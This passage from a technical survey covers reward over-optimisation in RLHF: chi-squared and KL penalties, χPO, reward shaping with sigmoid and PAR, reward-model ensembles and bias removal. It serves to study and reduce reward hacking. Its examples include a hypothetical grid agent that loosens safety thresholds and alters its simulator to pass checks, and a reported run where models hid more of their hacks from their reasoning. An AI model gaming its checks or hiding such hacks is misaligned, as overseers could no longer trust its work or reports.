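Another proposed remedy is to replace KL with a divergence that grows faster for rare responses. Cohen and colleagues point out that total variation distance would be worse than KL. It measures how much probability the policy moves, so moving 10% to an exploit adds the same penalty however rare the exploit was. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) tends to penalise shifts to rare responses more than KL does, because it is the policy's average of π/π_ref, minus 1, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio.

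A policy that always shows a behaviour with probability p under the reference model has a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. This is 4 for the common habit in the first table and 9,999 for the rare one, compared with KL divergences of 1.6 and 9.2 nats. In the heavy-tailed example, the three policies have chi-squared divergences of about 10, 100 and 1,000, so the penalty rises with the threshold instead of vanishing. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) has a similar result for the Rényi divergences of order above 1, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). At a fixed divergence, reward cannot grow without limit for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

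In the earlier three-response example, gold reward peaks at 1.43 under a KL penalty. Under a penalty of λ·χ², the factor multiplying each response's reference probability grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. Gold reward then peaks at 1.99 when λ is about 0.1, where the policy gives the good answer 99.8% of the time and the exploit 0.2%. Even if λ were about 80 times smaller, gold reward would still be 1.43, the peak under the KL penalty.

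The advantage disappears if the exploit is common. At a reference share of 2%, gold reward falls from the start under chi-squared, as it did under KL. Chi-squared also penalises common exploits less, relative to rare ones, than KL does. The penalty for the rare habit is about 2,500 times the penalty for the common one, which favours padding and flattery even more strongly over anything unusual. A brilliant answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries is penalised as heavily as an exploit of the same rarity.

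### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* derives the chi-squared penalty from the assumption that proxy and gold reward have a correlation ρ on the reference model's behaviour. Rescale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. Then

proxy = ρ · gold + √(1 − ρ²) · w

where w is an error with standard deviation 1 that doesn't correlate with the gold reward on the reference model's responses. Switching to another policy can change the average of such a quantity by at most √χ². Rearranging gives a lower limit on the improvement, measured in standard deviations:

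gain in gold ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the policy always shows the common habit, so χ² is 4. If proxy reward rises by 1.5 standard deviations, gold reward must rise by at least 0.70 standard deviations. For the rare habit, proxy reward would have to rise by 44 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any rise in gold reward.

The guarantee requires only finite variances, not independent errors or light tails. But it covers only policies close to the reference policy. Chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 22,000 for a policy 10 nats away. With ρ = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores, the guaranteed gain can't be positive beyond about 4 nats.

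The experiments are less dramatic than the theory. In the language model test, a large reward model stood in for the gold reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
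| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a large loss. The gap between them is 0.13, less than the spread of the KL runs, so the evidence that chi-squared gives better models is weak, though it did give more consistent ones. Gold reward is also an imperfect standard, since the researchers found that policies could exploit the larger reward model too if they optimised hard enough.

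*Correlated Proxies* also tests what the penalty should compare. A language model penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in actions can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step and patients ended up with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences in actions failed to improve on the reference policy. Penalising differences in the states and actions that the policy reached cut the loss by about a third, from 72,600 to 48,900 with KL. Switching from KL to chi-squared made much less difference, lowering the loss to 47,600.

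The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Nobody can directly compute the probability of reaching a state, so the researchers had to train a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate the divergence.

### Chi-squared without a reward model

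*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. DPO scores a response by β log z, where z = π/π_ref. The paper's method, χPO, instead scores it by λ(z + log z) and limits extreme score gaps, but leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The change amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty (defined as half of the quantity above) to the KL penalty. χPO keeps the KL penalty because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, a response's probability can fall to exactly zero, as eventually happens to the ordinary answer in the three-response example. The policy's probabilities would then no longer determine the reward.

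If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.05, the χPO optimum can make a response at most 21 times as likely as the reference model does. With a KL penalty and β = 0.05, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model can't exceed 0.21% under χPO.

An example based on theirs shows why this helps when data are scarce. The reference model gives a decent answer (reward 0.5) half the time and a useless one (reward 0) nearly all the rest of the time. It also gives an excellent answer and a bad one, each with probability 1 in 2,000. Neither of these appears in the preference data, so the learned reward may wrongly be highest for the bad one. If it is, at β = λ = 0.032, DPO's optimum gives the bad answer more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO's gives it 0.8% of the time. A larger β partly fixes this for DPO. At β = 0.15, which is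 about the best value here, DPO's optimum gives the bad answer 2.6% of the time and the useless one 3.3%.

Under the general guarantee, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the model can represent the regularised optimum, and that the scores are bounded. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee if preferences may be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

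They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Penalty weight (β or λ) | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

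At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. Poorly chosen settings do much less damage to χPO, although its win rate at a weight of 0.05 still fell by 8 points between two and four epochs. The comparison also slightly favours χPO, because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so the same weight restrains it more. A developer still has to tune λ, and the theory's best value depends on quantities nobody knows in advance.

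The main objection to a chi-squared penalty is that it suppresses rare good answers. The best reply is that a developer with little data about rare answers can't tell the good ones from the bad, so little is lost by being cautious. This reply doesn't hold when a reliable checker can identify the good answers.

### A very capable optimiser

The results so far concern the text a policy writes, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider rewards that depend on outcomes in the world, which they call consequentialist. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and good results in safety simulations. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that it still passes the simulations. Nobody has observed this case,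 but it shows why a capable agent could do more harm than an incompetent one, whose changes to the code would never pass review.

In their model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of acting without any knowledge of the environment, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. They assume the gap between the two is large, because a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world in ways people don't want.

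The paper then proves that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward. This minimum is a factor that depends on how rare good outcomes are, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. If that chance is small, the designer has to identify many good outcomes so that at least one is within reach.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the lower baseline contributes 0.01, and the chance of reaching any particular outcome is one in a billion. The proxy must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about the true reward. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the 65,000 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues supply at most 65,000 bits. But a reward model starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text about what people value, which should narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

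The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- The agent optimises a fixed proxy perfectly.
- Which outcomes are attainable has nothing to do with which are good.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about similar ones.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into categories whose members have the same reward, so the minimum depends on the chance of reaching a category. They argue that this chance could be just as small, because similar outcomes may be reachable only under the same circumstances. That is plausible for narrow categories but less so for broad ones such as "the grid keeps running". If the agent could reach some category half the time, the minimum in the example would fall below 5 bits.

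Whether a catastrophe is possible also depends on the assumed gap between the baselines. Aouad and colleagues use a similar model in which choosing without any information gives the same average reward as pursuing an arbitrary goal. In that model, optimising a poor proxy can waste effort but can't cause a catastrophe.

The theorem implies that, for a capable optimiser, improving a fixed reward may not be enough, so safety has to come partly from limiting optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can provide this limit. However little information the designer can give, some combination of proxy reward and penalty strength gives better results than uninformed behaviour. They don't show how to find that combination, and the result doesn't cover every proxy. Their penalty also keeps the agent close to policies that contain no information about the environment. A language model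 used as the reference already contains a lot of information, so staying close to it is a weaker limit on what the agent can do.

They also suggest updating the reward as the agent acts. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the proxy is no longer fixed. Bai and colleagues did a simple version of this by retraining weekly, but it depended on crowdworkers being able to judge the new responses.

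## Can the reward be reshaped so that hard optimisation does less harm?

A developer can limit how much reward a policy gets for an extreme score. If two responses score far above anything the reference model usually writes, the gap between their scores may well reflect an error in the proxy. Flattening the reward at high scores removes most of the incentive to seek the higher one. But if the proxy scores a bad response above a good one, flattening preserves that order, so other methods try to correct the scores themselves.

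### Flattening high scores

The table compares three functions that limit high scores. Each is applied to the response's score minus that of a reference response to the same prompt, such as a sample from the reference model. The sigmoid is σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the log-sigmoid is its logarithm.

| Score minus reference score | Clipped to between −2 and 2 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
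|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Raising a score from 4 to 8 adds 4 points to the unshaped reward, nothing to the clipped reward, and about 0.018 points with either the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid. At β = 0.05, a 4-point gain multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by e^80 in the tilted distribution, while a 0.018-point gain multiplies them by about 1.4. The two curves differ more at low scores. Raising a score from −4 to 0 adds 3.3 points with the log-sigmoid and 0.48 with the sigmoid, so the log-sigmoid pushes the model away from poor responses more strongly.

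In the three-response example from earlier, the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit have proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 4. With the ordinary answer as the reference, the sigmoid turns these into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The step from ordinary to good is now almost four times as large as the step from good to exploit, and the peak gold reward rises from 1.43 to 1.94. The exploit still overtakes the good answer if β is small enough. Clipping rewards at 2 would prevent this, because the good answer and the exploit would have equal rewards and the exploit would stay 999 times rarer at any β. However, a better answer that deserved a 3 would also get the same reward as the good answer.

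Flattening the reward helps much less when the exploit is common. If the reference model wrote the exploit 2% of the time, in place of some ordinary answers, gold reward under the sigmoid would rise only from 0.10 to 0.16 before falling.

### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from an explicit goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The policy should then write what the reference model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to

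π_ref(y) · P(good | y)

At β = 1, the tilted distribution is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(u(y)), where u is the reward used in training. This equals π_ref conditioned on the output being good if u(y) = log P(good | y). The Bradley–Terry formula gives P(good | y) = σ(r − r_ref), where r is the original reward and r_ref is a reference reward. With a smaller β, the tilted distribution weights π_ref(y) by P(good | y)^(1/β) instead.

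Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by log(999/99) = 2.31, so at β = 1 training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. At β = 0.1 the factors are 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for the log-sigmoid. A learned reward model can hardly distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably, so the factor of 11 billion would mostly amplify noise.

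The researchers tested the transform with a small PaLM 2 model, using PPO and Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained one set of policies for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, with a range of β values. For helpfulness, the reference score was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

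Policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates at every KL distance, as judged by both a larger reward model and PaLM 2. At a similar KL, they also had fewer very high and very low scores, which suggests that training had focused more on prompts where the answers were still poor. These policies relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

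The larger reward model isn't independent of the proxies, because it was trained on the same preference data. For helpfulness, a response also counted as a win if the larger model scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which is the level the transform targets. But Wang and colleagues got consistent results with other cut-offs, and the PaLM 2 judge compared pairs of responses directly, so these choices are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

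Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the log-ratio formula, since this subtracts the same constant from the reward of every response to a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score gave worse results than the raw reward. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the same raw score can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Leaving out the reference score amounts to using zero as the reference for every prompt, which may flatten the reward on some prompts before the policy has learned anything and have almost no effect on others.

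### Adding several rewards

The log-sigmoid is also useful when a developer combines several rewards. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while response B beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores sum to log 81 for both responses, so training on that sum does not favour either one. The log-sigmoids sum to the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. That product is 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B, so training at β = 1 multiplies the probability of A relative to B by about 1.8.

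If the two judgments of a given response are independent, the product of their probabilities is the probability that the response is good in both respects. A very high score on one property then can't make up for a poor score on the other.

Wang and colleagues tested this with best-of-n for up to 191 samples and with PPO. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. With one reward, best-of-n would pick the same response before and after the transform, but with two, the transform can change which response has the highest total. The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores under best-of-n and in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model. Policies had little opportunity for reward hacking in these cases, so most of the advantage probably came from requiring both properties. Further from the starting model, hacking hurt the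 policies trained on the raw sum, and the transformed sum's advantage grew.

Bai and colleagues dealt with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by changing the mix of prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that their sum makes this unnecessary. But because of the same conflict, they used only helpfulness prompts in their own combined PPO runs, so they did not test whether the sum works with a balanced mix.

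### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose using the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR) because this value is the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the policy's response to the reference response. By default, PAR averages the value over ten reference responses per prompt, but using one worked about as well.

They also give a reason for bounding the reward that doesn't depend on errors in the proxy. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn, and updates the policy according to how far the outcome differs from the prediction. When rewards can be very large, they vary more and are harder to predict, so the policy's updates become erratic. The researchers prove that with bounded rewards, the variance of what the critic has to predict is at most 1/(1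 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the limit one million, so the theorem guarantees very little. Bounding does still limit how much each reward varies, since a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset, with β = 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each final policy's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below correct for answer length. DeepSeek-V3 also scored conversations out of 10 on MT-Bench, a separate test.

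| Reward used in training | Win rate | Length relative to the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one spread around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
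| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

Policies trained on the unshaped reward learned to produce text that nobody would want. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Another, trained on a different dataset, answered a request to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas by praising the Caribbean's beaches and resorts at length.

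Clipping probably failed because its limits move with the policy's scores. If the average score rises from 2 to 8 and the spread stays at 1, the upper limit rises from 3 to 9, so higher scores can always earn more reward. Standardising has the same problem. With a running minimum and maximum, the range can only widen, so each new record shrinks the reward differences between existing scores.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid is harder to explain, because above the reference score it has nearly the same shape as the sigmoid. The main differences are the higher reference score (the 85th percentile again) and the stronger pressure on low scores. Wang and colleagues also tried many values of β and needed smaller ones than for the raw reward to reach the same KL. The log-sigmoid policy beat the starting model on MT-Bench, so it hadn't collapsed like the policy trained on the raw reward.

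### Is PAR just a weaker reward?

Using the same β for every method makes the comparison hard to interpret, because PAR also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, and increasingly so as scores rise. Near the reference score, the sigmoid rises by 0.25 per point of raw score, so β = 0.005 restrains the policy as much as β = 0.02 would with the unshaped reward. Four points above the reference score, the sigmoid rises by 0.018 per point, and the equivalent β is about 0.28.

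Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped training with the unshaped reward, lowering the proxy reward and increasing the win rate. Lowering a simple ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues take this as support for bounded rewards, but the β result also means that an unshaped reward with a well-chosen β would have done better than the 0.1% in the table.

The shape of the curve also seems to matter. The researchers tried a curve that stays nearly flat until the score is well above the reference and then rises steeply. The policy trained with it learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward. Sigmoid-like functions also led to lower win rates when they didn't subtract a reference score.

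Fu and colleagues then trained with the three best methods for a second epoch. The win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling and with WARM, a method that averages several reward models, but stayed high with PAR.

Across methods, the reward model's preference scores matched the judge's win rates reasonably well up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. The sigmoid reaches 0.8 at 1.4 points above the reference score, where it is still rising at 64% of its maximum rate. PAR therefore keeps rewarding some improvement in the range where the scores are unreliable. Fu and colleagues say it is still an open question how quickly the reward should level off.

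### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with the unshaped reward. They trained four base models on Anthropic's helpfulness data and used GPT-5-nano to judge each trained model against its starting model.

With PPO, the unshaped reward caused ordinary over-optimisation in Gemma2-2B after about 10,000 steps. Between about steps 1,500 and 2,500, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell while its proxy reward rose. The proxy reward then collapsed too, and the win rate dropped to zero. Llama3.1-8B collapsed in a similar way. Shaping the reward with PAR prevented both collapses and kept Llama's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with both rewards and didn't collapse with either.

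A falling proxy reward suggests that training broke down, perhaps because the critic became unreliable. This is a different problem from over-optimisation, so some of PAR's benefit may come from keeping PPO stable.

The results with other algorithms fit this explanation. PAR helped a lot with A2C, which also uses a critic. Gemma2-2B ended at a 40% win rate with the unshaped reward and about 74% with PAR. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward, but ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 84% with the unshaped reward and 81% with PAR.

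GRPO may also undo part of the shaping, because it rescales the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a group has only two responses, scoring 4 and 8 points above the reference. PAR shrinks the gap between them from 4 points to 0.018, but after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the gap is the same as it would be without PAR. In larger groups, the shaping still changes the relative gaps between responses.

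DPO, which has no separate reward to reshape, often did as well as PAR or better. In the Llama comparison with GRPO, DPO reached about 74% and PAR reached 62%. But PAR beat DPO when the researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO.

To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and PAR. One preferred the policy's response 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of the comparisons and with the judge on about 75%. This is good evidence that the judge's average was about right for PAR, but the sample included no responses from training without reward shaping.

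Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. The 70.8% in the table comes from the end of the epoch, after the unshaped policy had collapsed. PAR mainly gives the developer a longer period in which to stop training.

### Asking several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, because an exploit that gets a high score from one may not get a high score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The invented example below uses five reward models and a multiple of 0.5, the value that worked best in the paper's best-of-n experiments.

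| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one reward model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools all five | 1 | 3 from each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the response that fools one reward model above the good answer, while the other two methods rank the good answer higher. None of the three methods helps when all five reward models make the same mistake.

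The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained five proxies on the same preferences with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

With best-of-n for up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single proxy's when the labels were correct, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles that used the lowest score or penalised variance showed no over-optimisation, but those that used the mean score did when they were trained on the wrong labels.

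Under PPO, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. With a single proxy, they needed β = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and this larger penalty noticeably lowered the gold score. In the runs with wrong labels, disagreement among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy that optimised the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some of the proxies overrated.

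Coste and colleagues found little benefit from a fifth proxy over four. Using larger proxies or more preference data didn't remove the ensembles' advantage.

All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, so they are likely to share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also studied ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The researchers observed that policies trained for helpfulness tend to format answers as lists. If all the reward models learned from the same data to score lists highly, an ensemble would do so with as much confidence as a single reward model.

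Ensembles also take more memory and computation, because every response needs several scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. The pessimistic best-of-n method described earlier does something similar by penalising unfamiliar responses.

WARM (weight averaged reward models) trains several reward models and averages their weights into one model, so scoring a response takes no longer than with a single reward model. Fu and colleagues built a version from five reward models with different seeds and learning rates. Training with it gave a 60.7% win rate after one epoch, ahead of the log-sigmoid but behind PAR. Unlike an ensemble, WARM can't be used to see where the reward models disagree, because the merged model gives only one score.

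### Removing a known bias

If developers know what a reward model overrates, they can try to remove that part of the score. ODIN does this for length. It trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that doesn't, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the ODIN policy had a win rate of 0.0% and wrote the longest answers of any method, about four times as long as the starting model's. This is probably because the second output was unrelated to length only on the kinds of responses in the preference data. Once the policy writes different text, longer answers may score higher for other reasons, such as containing more words that raise the score. But Fu and colleagues used one base model and a very small β, and the unshaped reward also failed at that β, so the result doesn't show that ODIN fails in general.

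In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find biases without deciding in advance where to look. They take a policy already trained with RLHF and train a network to pick out its response from a group in which the others came from the model before RLHF. By the tilted-distribution formula, the network's score estimates the reward that would explain the difference between the two models. The score's correlation with the true training reward was at least 0.89 in all their configurations.

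The researchers then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. Each response's score becomes a sum of feature contributions, which people can inspect one by one. To find the features behind an exploit, the researchers collect a few responses that show it and flag every feature that raises the score on those responses by at least two standard deviations more than usual.

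Developers can retrain the policy without the flagged features, subtract their contribution as a penalty, or cap it. They can also skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune the model on its own responses that score well for legitimate reasons. Beigi and colleagues report that these methods reduced reward hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of the original. The procedure still needs examples of the exploit, so it is more useful for repairing known faults than for finding unnoticed ones.

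Dropping a feature from the reward is safer than penalising it. If a flagged feature responds to length, dropping it removes the reward for padding, while penalising it rewards short answers even when a question needs a long one.

A penalty can also hide a fault. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one small run, the training signal also applied to the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

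### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

When the reward has several parts, each may stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues set a threshold for each part so that training doesn't push it beyond the range where it is reliable.

The capping method of Beigi and colleagues shows how such a limit can work in practice. It subtracts λ times the capped reward from the objective and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

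λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average reward − limit))

Suppose a reward for detail is useful up to an average of 2, and the policy's current average is 2.4. With a step size α of 0.1, λ rises by 0.04 at each update while the average stays at 2.4. If the average falls below 2, λ shrinks, and the cap has no effect once λ reaches zero. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller much like this to hold KL at a target.

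A limit on the average score doesn't restrict individual responses. A policy could average 2 by scoring 0 on half its responses and 4 on the rest. A sigmoid discourages this, because a mixture of 0 and 4 earns 0.74 on average, while scoring 2 every time earns 0.88. However, a sigmoid always gives a slightly larger reward for a higher score, whereas a cap can stop the reward from rising past a chosen level.

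The limits are hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that Moskovitz and colleagues' thresholds require queries to the true reward, so the method needs the same kind of gold labels as a search for the turning point. The right limit for one reward may also depend on the others. For example, a limit that suits a reward for detail could be too high if another reward also favours long answers.

### A higher peak or a later fall?

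Best-of-n with a single reward distinguishes methods that reshape the proxy from methods that correct it. PAR and the log-sigmoid preserve the order of responses to the same prompt, so best-of-n selects the same responses with or without them, and its peak does not change. Ensembles, WARM and ODIN can change the order, so they can raise the peak if the new order is better.

In reinforcement learning, reshaping can raise the peak even if it keeps responses in the same order, because it changes how much reward each improvement earns. The three-response example shows this is possible, but the evidence from real training is mixed. Wang and colleagues found higher win rates at every KL, which implies a higher peak, at least according to their judges. Fu and colleagues found hardly any improvement in the best checkpoint, so the main evidence for PAR is that it delays the fall and prevents collapse.

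The case for ensembles is somewhat stronger. The 30% and 75% gains compare final scores, so they partly reflect declines that the ensembles avoided. But policies trained on a single proxy had lower gold scores even when β was large enough to prevent over-optimisation, which suggests that the ensembles also raised the peak gold score. All these scores come from one gold reward model, and the policy had only 1.4 billion parameters.

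Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up learning and MARA to increase variety, rather than to reduce the harm from hard optimisation. Gradient regularisation beat a KL penalty even with early stopping, so its gains did not come only from delaying the drop in performance.

A later fall in quality still helps, because a developer who can run only a few checks is less likely to miss a wide peak. Fu and colleagues also suggest stopping when PAR's training reward levels off, since the win rate was high around that point in their experiments. This would save a lot of evaluation, but relying on it is risky because the sigmoid levels off whenever raw scores are well above the reference score, whether the policy raised them by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model.
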